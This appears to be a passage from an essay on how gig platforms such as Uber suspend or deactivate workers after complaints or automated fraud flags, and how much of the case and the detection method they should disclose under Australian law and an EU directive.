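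On these invented figures, a platform would be right to suspend all 103 drivers while it investigates, but it should not dismiss them all without a hearing, because one in seven has done nothing wrong. Under the Australian Code, a platform can suspend drivers for safety reasons based on complaints alone, and it needs only reasonable grounds to remove them permanently. When Uber has broken the procedure, it has to prove the alleged conduct to the Commission, so it could protect more riders by following the procedure.

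That reply is less convincing when the breach is minor. The Commission reinstated one driver after 16 complaints, including complaints of speeding, causing a crash and making sexualised comments, according to So. HR Leader describes a reinstatement in which commissioner Oanh Tran found fault with the wording of Uber's warnings, but such a flaw doesn't make a driver any safer. Compensation and a fresh review could resolve such cases, but under the Australian law the Commission can order lost pay only if it also orders the worker's reactivation.

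Nicole Ashcroft, Uber's head of safety, wants the government to change the law so that platforms can act on patterns of complaints. Michael Kaine, who leads the Transport Workers' Union, replies that Uber should invest in "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms". These positions are partly compatible, since a careful human investigation would also give Uber the evidence it needs to keep a dangerous driver off the platform.

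Such an investigation has to start early. An employee could ask the riders for details within a day and save the raw speed data before anyone deletes it. The Code requires platforms to keep only the records they consider reasonably necessary to show that they followed it.

### Telling workers what they are accused of

Platforms also fear that explanations will help fraudsters and expose the customers who complained. Uber told the Commission that it routinely leaves the trip, date and place out of its warnings to protect riders from revenge. The Code lets a platform withhold information about a person if it has reasonable grounds to think that disclosure may endanger them. But Commissioner Lim ruled that this doesn't give Uber "carte blanche" to withhold details in every case, and Uber had offered no evidence that Warraich was a threat to anyone.

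Sharing the details of a complaint can endanger the passenger in some cases, because a driver who knows the time of a trip can often work out who complained and may remember where he dropped her off. For an allegation of assault, the platform could give the details to a union representative who agrees not to pass them on, or ask the driver to send all his camera footage from a particular week. Either would have given Warraich a better chance to defend himself than a message that didn't identify the comments or the evening.

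With fraud, there is often no customer to protect, and the platform can separate the facts of the case from the method of detection. Petra needs to know that two phones were online under her account on Monday evening. She doesn't need to know that the software blocks accounts with a score of 0.90 or more, or how many points a second device adds. An honest courier can answer the facts with a receipt, while a fraudster learns little new from them.

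The directive goes further by requiring platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated systems and how much each one matters. This could help some fraudsters adapt, but platforms can reduce that risk by describing broad categories, such as device and location data, without giving exact thresholds. If a dispute reaches court, the judge can order the platform to disclose confidential evidence and restrict who sees it, so protecting a trade secret doesn't justify keeping the court from learning how the software reached its result.
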